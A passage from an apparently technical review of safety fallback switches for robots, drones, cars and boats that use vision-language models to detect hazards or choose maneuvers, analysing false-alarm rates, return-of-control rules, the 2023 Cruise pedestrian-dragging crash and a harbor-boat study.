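A second test used images from a driving simulator, with anomalies such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. One detector embedded the images directly with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It caught 86 percent of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary images. The team then removed every route on which an anomaly occurred from the stored scenes. This made the test routes new to the detector, and false alarms rose to 57 percent. CLIP's embeddings reflect how a scene looks as well as what it contains, so the detector raised false alarms on ordinary but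 unfamiliar streets.

A detector that embedded a written list of the objects in the scene did better, with false alarms rising from 5 to 19 percent. Its accuracy was 94 percent with correct lists taken from the simulator, but at most 70 percent with lists from a real object detector. The object detector often described ordinary stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", which made them look like the billboard. Part of the problem was that simulated images differ from the photographs the object detector was trained on, so the drop in accuracy might be smaller with a real camera.

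### What newer tests have found

Small models have become more useful as triggers since 2024, but their error rates are still above one percent. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to recognize when a robot arm has failed at a step of its task. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they created failure examples from successful runs, for instance by changing the written instruction so that it no longer matched the video. On three sets of real-world recordings not used in training, the model correctly judged 77 to 86 percent of the steps. GPT-4o, a much more general model, scored 77 to 80 percent.

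That is good for a model of this size, but it still misjudged between one in seven and one in four steps. The figures also combine missed failures with false alarms, and most of the failures were botched tasks, such as a missed grasp, rather than dangerous events.

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, got better results by combining models. They asked two small models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, whether the vehicle ahead was dangerously close in a simulated view from above. Each model judged the original image and a mirrored copy, and the system reported a hazard if at least two of the four answers were yes. The team chose the models and the voting rule using 16 images, then tested them on 272 others. The combined system caught 95.8 percent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 5 percent of the safe images. Gemma alone,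 judging only the original images, caught 82.1 percent and raised false alarms on 8.3 percent.

The images came from only 12 simulated runs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the average of the two success rates is wide, from 89.5 to 99 percent. The hazard was also defined by a distance, which the classic switch can already handle. A conventional program measured that distance from the same images with an average error of 9 centimeters. The experiment is good evidence that voting helps, but it provides little evidence about whether these models would recognize a burning roof.

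De Curtò and colleagues also checked whether models used the camera image. One model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, chose to slow down on 142 of 144 road images, whatever they showed. Such a model can look safe in a simulator, where a policy that always slowed down crashed in 3 percent of runs and a scripted controller that knew every vehicle's position crashed in 37.5 percent. A low crash rate is weak evidence that a trigger recognizes danger, so engineers should also test the trigger with blank images and images from other scenes.

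None of these tests repeats the air-taxi experiment, and they mostly use small models instead of the strongest ones of 2026, so they can't show how much the best models have improved since GPT-4.

Many monitors still take their thresholds from successful runs alone. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), which monitors the internal state of a model that controls a robot arm, does this when no recordings of failures are available. The paper limits its claims about calibration to conditions like those in the calibration data. The jump from 5 to 57 percent in the driving test shows why that limit is necessary.

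### How false alarms add up

If a drone checks the scene 10 times a second with a 5 percent false alarm rate per check, and the errors are independent, it gets a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. If each one starts a wait of 3.1 seconds, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average response time, the drone spends about 60 percent of the flight waiting. If the model then confirms 28 percent of the false alarms, as it did for harmless anomalies in the air-taxi test, the drone abandons its delivery after about 18 seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the rate per check would have to be below 0.003 percent.

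A common remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If each check has an independent probability p of an alarm, the average number of checks before n alarms in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p)).

For p = 0.05 and n = 3, this is about 8,420 checks, so the drone gets a false alarm every 14 minutes instead of every 2 seconds. But requiring three alarms in a row makes the response to real hazards slower and less reliable. The third check comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and if each check has a 95 percent chance of catching a hazard, the chance that all of the first three catch it is only 86 percent. If the misses were independent, later checks would soon make up for this, and the chance of having had three alarms in a row would reach 98.6 percent by the sixth check.

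Real errors are not independent. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, for example, sets off the detector in every image that shows it. Suppose the view changes completely every 10 seconds and the detector's output stays the same in between. A 5 percent false alarm rate then causes one false alarm every 200 seconds on average, and requiring three alarms in a row makes no difference. Misses also repeat. If the detector mistakes a fire for a red tarpaulin in the first image, it will probably do so in the next fifty, so the miss rate stays at 5 percent however often the drone checks.

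Some models' answers also vary at random, and repeated checks do help with that. When de Curtò and colleagues submitted identical images twice, MiniCPM-V-4.5 never changed its answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its answer on 2 percent of the images, and Kimi-K3, in the configuration they used, did so on 79 percent.

A second check is most useful when it differs from the first, for instance by using another model, sensor or viewing angle. Even then, some errors coincide. The two-model system's vote missed 4.2 percent of the hazards, but it would have missed only about 2 percent if all four votes had been independent and had Gemma's miss rate.

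### What false alarms cost

Most alarms will be false if hazards are rare. Suppose one flight in a thousand meets a hazard, and the trigger diverts 95 percent of those flights and 5 percent of the others. In 100,000 flights, it causes 95 justified diversions and 4,995 unnecessary ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the diversions are justified.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose engineers could lower the miss rate from 5 to 4 percent by letting the false alarm rate rise from 5 to 6 percent. In 100,000 flights, they would catch one more hazard and cause 999 more unnecessary diversions. The change is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is at least 999 times as harmful as an unnecessary diversion. That may be true of a fire that could destroy the drone and injure people, but probably not of a puddle that might wet the parcel.

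A standard measure of a detector can hide this choice. When recordings of failures are available, Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by a criterion such as Youden's statistic, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Under this statistic, raising the detection rate by one percentage point counts as much as lowering the false alarm rate by one. That weighting would be right for the delivery drone only if a missed hazard did exactly 999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

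De Curtò and colleagues measured the effect of too much caution on a simulated ground robot. With a planner that had the obstacle positions, the robot reached its goal in 23 of 25 runs. When Gemma 4 gave the planner high-level commands based on camera images, it ordered a stop at 81.6 percent of steps, and the robot reached its goal in only 8 runs. The robot hit nothing in either case, so the extra stops didn't reduce collisions.

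In a harder test, the planner did not know where the obstacles were. It collided in 31 of 32 runs on its own and in 11 with the model's commands. The model's caution prevented collisions, but it also kept the robot from ever reaching its goal. The model in these tests gave commands rather than triggering a fallback, but a trigger that stopped the robot as often would have much the same effect.

### A switch that never fired

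The components around a trigger can also cause problems, even when the trigger raises no alarms. *Causal Scene Narration*, a 2026 driving study by Yun Li and colleagues, tested a Simplex switch with LMDrive, a model that drives from images and text, as the complex controller and a rule-based planner as the fallback. One of the switch's two hand-written rules triggered the fallback if LMDrive's planned path did not match a command to turn left or right. The other triggered it if LMDrive applied the throttle for about 1.5 seconds but the car did not move.

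The study mainly aimed to improve the text given to LMDrive. The improved text includes distances and speeds and connects each command to the hazards that affect it, as in "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian". The team measured a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. They ran each setup five times on each of 16 simulated routes. The table shows the results for one version of the model, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

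| Text given to the model | Safety monitor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 32.49 ± 3.34 |
| Original | Simplex switch | 33.17 ± 1.42 |
| Original | Emergency braking | 22.02 ± 4.07 |
| Improved | None | 40.45 ± 3.79 |
| Improved | Simplex switch | 35.74 ± 1.37 |

With the improved text, adding the switch lowered the score by 4.71 points, yet neither rule fired in the 96 route runs for which the team logged the switch's decisions. The software around the switch also limited steering to 80 percent of its range and throttle to 90 percent at every step, even when there was no alarm. Li and colleagues conclude that these limits caused the drop. With the improved text, the model received information about hazards earlier and steered more sharply to avoid them, but the steering limit restricted those maneuvers. With the original text, the model rarely steered that sharply.

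This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by removing the limits. The two confidence intervals, 36.66 to 44.24 and 34.37 to 37.11, also overlap slightly. Because people wrote the rules, the result does not measure how often a learned trigger would be wrong. It still shows that engineers should compare the whole system with and without its safety layer, since counting alarms would have revealed no problem here.

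The absence of alarms doesn't show that the car was driving well either. It completed only about half of each route on average, so it often failed in ways that the two rules didn't cover.

The emergency braking monitor had the opposite fault. It braked whenever the car would hit something within 2 seconds at its current speed and course. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly until it ran out of time. The score fell by about a third, and the penalty for collisions and violations got worse. An overly sensitive monitor can therefore make a vehicle less safe as well as slower.

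### When the complex controller may take over again

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stays disabled after a switch until a person re-enables it. This is cautious, but a robot usually doesn't finish its task if the fallback stays in control forever. Jäger and colleagues let the switch return control when the system is "safe and stable". Other designs state that condition as a precise rule.

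Like the pendulum switch of Nesti and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture* returns control only with some margin, to prevent rapid alternation. The paper proposes two return rules:

- The software simulates the complex controller for a number of steps and returns control if it would not trigger the fallback in that time. An artificial pancreas in the paper uses this rule with 10 steps.
- The software returns control once the machine is far enough from the states that trigger the fallback.

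The paper applies the second rule to a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 meters per second. At that speed, the rover needs 0.2 meters to brake. It must also stop at least 0.2 meters from any obstacle, with another 0.01 meters added for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the rover's next position would be less than 0.41 meters from an obstacle. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. The rover needs five control steps to cover the extra 0.4 meters at top speed, so it can't trigger the fallback again immediately.

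The rover's software also retrains the complex controller while the fallback is driving, penalizing commands that would have triggered the switch. After about 71,000 updates, the number of test runs in which the controller would have triggered the fallback fell from 100 to 8 per 1,000. Without a change of this kind, a controller may repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control. The delivery drone, for example, will try to land in the fire again if neither the roof nor the controller has changed.

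*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses learned models to decide both when a simulated car should switch to the fallback and when it should switch back. Switching to the fallback has to be fast, so a neural network estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision, and the software picks the controller with the better score. The decision to switch back can take longer because the fallback is already driving. The software spends about a second searching through possible futures with changes in weather, traffic and sensor failures. It penalizes frequent switching only when deciding whether to switch back, so the penalty never discourages a switch to the fallback. It also never returns control at intersections or roundabouts, or during lane changes.

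The team compared this search with a simpler two-way switch that looked only one step ahead in both directions. Each method drove each of four tracks 30 times. With working sensors, the search failed to complete 1 of its 120 runs and the simpler switch 3, a difference too small to mean much. When the team permanently blocked the central camera during the drive, the search failed in 6 runs and the simpler switch in 33. The search returned control less often on most tracks with working sensors, but with the camera blocked it did so slightly more often on two of the four. Its advantage therefore seems to come from choosing better moments to switch, as well as from switching less often.

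Never returning control is also a risk. On one track, the fallback alone failed to complete any of its 30 runs, and so did a one-way switch.

These results are strong in simulation, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven approach is not verifiable. They allow for a verified check on the switch to the fallback, although the tests did not use one. With such a check, the learned model could still decide when to propose returning from the fallback.

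A simpler protection is a minimum holding time. In the driving study, if a rule had fired, the fallback would have kept control for at least 20 steps, or about 1 second. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, because if the complex controller also had one, the switch would have to ignore any alarm during that time.

One second is far too short for a semantic alarm, because smoke can hide a fire for longer. Neural Simplex's rules are also hard to apply here, since a simulation of the drone's motion can't predict whether the camera will see flames. Engineers could require the anomaly score to stay well below the alarm threshold for a while, but a low score means only that the scene looks familiar.

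### What may a foundation model's "all clear" do?

In AESOP, when the slow reasoner classifies a flagged anomaly as harmless, the drone returns to normal flight with its physical guarantee intact. But protection from the flagged danger then depends on the model being right, and GPT-4 wrongly cleared 11 percent of the dangerous anomalies in the air-taxi test.

An "all clear" from a model is less reliable when the danger was more likely beforehand. At GPT-4's error rates, the danger remains in about 0.25 percent of the scenes it clears if 2 percent of alarms are real, and in 11 percent if half are. So it is reasonable to let a model dismiss an alarm that is probably false, such as one caused by a keyboard on the ground. But if a thermal camera has also detected heat, the model's judgment alone should not be enough to dismiss the alarm.

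Ending a fallback calls for stronger evidence than starting one, partly because the model may get many chances to make a mistake. Suppose GPT-4 rechecks a burning roof every 18.9 seconds, its average response time, and a single "all clear" restarts the landing. With an independent 11 percent chance of error on each check, the model would wrongly send the drone back to the roof after about 3 minutes on average. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the model might keep recognizing the fire for an hour, or fail as soon as the smoke changed.

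One stricter rule accepts an "all clear" only if several different checks agree, and otherwise continues the fallback. In the two-model system of de Curtò and colleagues, all four votes agreed on 65 percent of the images. The models missed 0.8 percent of the hazards in that group, compared with 4.2 percent when any two votes were enough for an alarm. However, the robot has to wait or ask a person whenever the votes are split.

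Engineers can also limit what an "all clear" permits. It could apply only to the object the model examined, so that a new object would raise a new alarm. It could also allow the drone to fly back toward the roof but not to land. The drone would hover at a height from which it could still reach the field and take new images from closer up. It would begin the final descent only if the trigger cleared those images too, because an alarm after touchdown would come too late.

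## Is the fallback itself safe in the scene that set off the alarm?

The fallback is not always safe. Engineers verify it against a model of the robot and its surroundings. A semantic alarm is evidence that this model omits something, and whatever it omits may make the fallback dangerous too. For example, if a delivery drone diverts from a burning apartment block to land in a field, the residents may have gathered there.

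Tests on ordinary days would barely reveal this. Suppose one flight in a thousand meets a fire, and people occupy the field on 30 percent of those flights but on only 1 percent of ordinary ones. People would then occupy the field on 1.03 percent of all flights, so the field would look almost as safe as if fires made no difference. The 30 percent figure is the relevant one for flights that meet a fire, which need the fallback most.

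### What the theorems take as given

For Fallback-Safe MPC, Sinha and colleagues define formally what it means for a simple controller, π, to keep the robot in its safe destination set, R:

f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R for every state x in R and every disturbance w within the stated bound.

Here f is the model of the robot's motion and g(x) is the sensor readings that remain after a failure. A drone on the ground with its motors off meets this condition because it stays where it is. The theorem assumes engineers have already supplied such a set. AESOP's theorem assumes the same for each of its destinations.

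The limits don't cover some dangers, such as a crowd. Neither theorem requires the path to the destination to be free of these dangers, or the destination to stay free of them while the drone is there.

Sinha and colleagues warn that a naive fallback, such as landing wherever the drone is, can create new hazards. In their simulated road crossing, the planner avoided landing on the road because they had marked it as unsafe in advance. If people had been beside the road, the planner could have landed the drone on them without violating its constraints.

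### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows that a fallback can make an emergency worse. The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) commissioned and later released the main technical account, an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's collision-detection system triggered the fallback, not a foundation model.

A human-driven Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had tracked her correctly until then, but began to lose track of her within a second of the first impact. It detected something in the road ahead and started to brake a quarter of a second before contact, but it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and its left front wheel ran over her.

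The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after this kind of side collision. Just before the impact, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view. The system therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it, and selected the pull-over response. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error caused the system to reject that position.

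After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one wheel's rotation didn't match the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the wrong position, rather than the failure to classify the woman, caused the pullover. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

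Unlike the burning roof, the crash began with a perception error. Some understanding of the scene could still have helped, since a person who has just been struck and disappeared from view is probably still nearby. The car was physically able to pull over, so checking for that would not have helped.

The industry calls the goal of such a maneuver a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, and that the risk need not be minimal. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should know the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the pullover was already under way.

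According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary from the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they might pull over after a collision when they should stay put. The company said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

Always staying put can also be unsafe, since a car stopped on a railroad crossing would need to move. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic in earlier incidents may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly.

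### Letting a model choose the maneuver

If no single fallback suits every scene, a model that can interpret the scene could choose one. A vision-language model does this on the harbor boat built by Christensen and colleagues, selecting a numbered path or holding position until a remote operator takes over. The design follows a draft International Maritime Organization code that requires an autonomous ship to enter a predefined fallback, notify its operator and accept human control at any time.

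The team tested the choices on 40 harbor scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The diver's flags and the people in the water were real. An image generator added the fires and the warning signs to photographs taken from the boat.

At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them approved of it. The team asked each model three times and used the majority choice, or defaulted to holding position if there was no majority. They also scored simple rules that use only geometry. The table compares the two best rules with the best model, GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort.

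| Hazard | Always hold position | Always take the path farthest right | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 6 of 10 acceptable | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Diver's flag | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Person in the water | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Warning sign | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All scenes | 18 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

Holding position was usually acceptable near a warning sign but almost never near a diver's flag, and steering right had the opposite pattern, so any single maneuver fixed in advance would have been a poor choice for some hazards. Other geometric rules did worse. Taking the path with the most clearance was acceptable in 12 scenes, and keeping the current course in only 5.

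GPT-5's lead is less certain than it looks. It was the best of 21 model configurations tested on the same 40 scenes, which biases its score upward, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from 52 to 80 percent, overlaps those of both rules in the table. A rule that held position for fires and signs and steered right for flags and people would also have scored 27. That rule is easy to write in hindsight, and the boat could follow it only if it knew which hazard it faced. Much of the model's value may therefore come from recognizing the hazard, and less from choosing the path.

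The raters also marked the best option in each scene, and the team kept up to three when raters disagreed. GPT-5 chose one of these options in 19 scenes. Holding position was among them in 15 scenes and steering right in only 5, though steering right was often tolerable.

The models were better at describing the scenes than at choosing paths. A language model graded their descriptions from 0 to 1 against answers written by people. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored 0.87 and took 30 seconds, and high effort doubled the time without improving the score. But for all four hazards, GPT-4.1's path choices scored the same as always holding position. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose a good maneuver.

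Reducing GPT-5's effort from low to minimal cut its response time from about 17 seconds to 7, but its choices were then acceptable in 24 scenes instead of 27.

For the ten fire scenes, the team also simulated the boat's movement at 1 knot. With GPT-5's choices, the boat was on average 0.3 meters closer to the fire after 10 seconds but 3.5 meters farther away after a minute. More than half of that gain came from one scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 meters farther away. The average gain in the other nine was about 1.7 meters. Steering right brought the boat 2.9 meters closer on average, and holding position left the distance unchanged. All the paths led forward from the bow, so the model could not choose to back away from a fire.

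Finally, the team ran the system five times on the real boat, with a diver's flag mounted on a buoy. They raised the alert by hand, so these runs didn't test detection. In the run they describe in detail, GPT-5 recognized the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, clear of the buoy. The operator then took over and steered the boat to a dock. The joystick starts at half strength immediately and rises to full strength as the software's command fades out.

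All five operators took over safely, though three had never driven a boat. Several were unsure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. A human override protects the boat only if the operator knows whether the software is steering.

### What an approved menu secures

An approved menu is meant to contain only maneuvers that the boat can carry out, but none of them has to be right for the scene. The probability of a suitable choice is

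P(the menu contains a suitable option) × P(the model picks one, if it does).

Suppose the menu contains a suitable option in 90 percent of scenes, and the model picks one in 75 percent of those. Its choice is then suitable in 67.5 percent of scenes. A perfect model would raise that to 90 percent, and only a better menu could raise it further. But a longer menu gives the model more ways to choose badly.

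The harbor scores can't separate these two factors. Christensen and colleagues counted a rater who found every option unacceptable as a vote for holding position, so the scores don't show how often no option was suitable. They acknowledge that the safest action may lie outside the camera's view. The ratings also measure what people preferred after looking at one photograph, which may differ from what would have prevented an injury.

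Having several fallbacks helps only if the system detects the anomaly, and the team states that the selector does not guarantee detection. In a separate test, a fast detector caught all ten artificial anomalies and raised false alarms on about 4 percent of 100 ordinary images. This is encouraging, but ten anomalies are too few to establish a low miss rate.

### What to check before offering a destination

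Software could remove some bad options before the model sees the menu. Besides confirming that the robot can reach a destination, it could check:

- **The age of the information.** Like FORTRESS, the software could recheck a stored landing site just before using it.
- **The route.** A clear field is a poor choice if the path to it leads through the smoke.
- **The sensors.** Smoke that hides the roof may also hide the field. A fallback that depends on the camera may then fail just when the drone needs it.
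- **Missing people.** The Cruise car last classified the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her, and it drove off 1.83 seconds after the impact. If it had refused to move until it had located everyone it had recently tracked nearby, it would have stayed where it was.
- **Whether the robot can change course later.** A drone that is hovering near a field can still leave if people appear. Once it has landed among them, taking off again may be dangerous.

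Each check should return clear, unsafe or unknown. If an object detector finds nobody in a smoky image, the field may still be occupied, so the check should return unknown.

Even an imperfect check can help a lot. In the earlier example, people occupy the field on 30 percent of flights that meet a fire. If a check passes 10 percent of occupied fields and 95 percent of empty ones, the chance that a field that passes is occupied falls to about 4 percent. Engineers would have to measure those rates in scenes with hazards at both the original landing site and the destination. If the same model raises the alarm and checks the field, they should also test whether it makes related mistakes in both places.

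### When no option is known to be safe

If every destination fails its checks or remains unknown, the robot should usually do whatever keeps the most options open, such as hovering or slowing down, while it gathers information and calls a person. Suppose the drone has enough battery for 180 seconds of flight and needs 60 seconds to reach the field and land. It can spend up to 120 seconds, minus a safety margin, viewing the field from another angle or waiting for an operator. This works only if the drone can wait safely, which it can't do by hovering in thick smoke.

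The drone also needs a default for when that time runs out. Engineers can reuse the ranking of fallbacks they prepare for a late answer, as long as it puts people ahead of the drone and its parcel. Ditching the drone in a pond might be better than landing it in a parking lot that nobody has been able to check.

Even a cautious default can be a poor choice. For example, holding position near a diver's flag was usually a poor choice. Robots can also act without moving. Christensen and colleagues suggest adding radio calls in the future, and a drone could sound a siren before it descends.

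Engineers can make these situations rarer by routing the drone so that a recently checked destination is always within reach. Over a dense city, the drone would then have to fly longer routes and could not serve some addresses.
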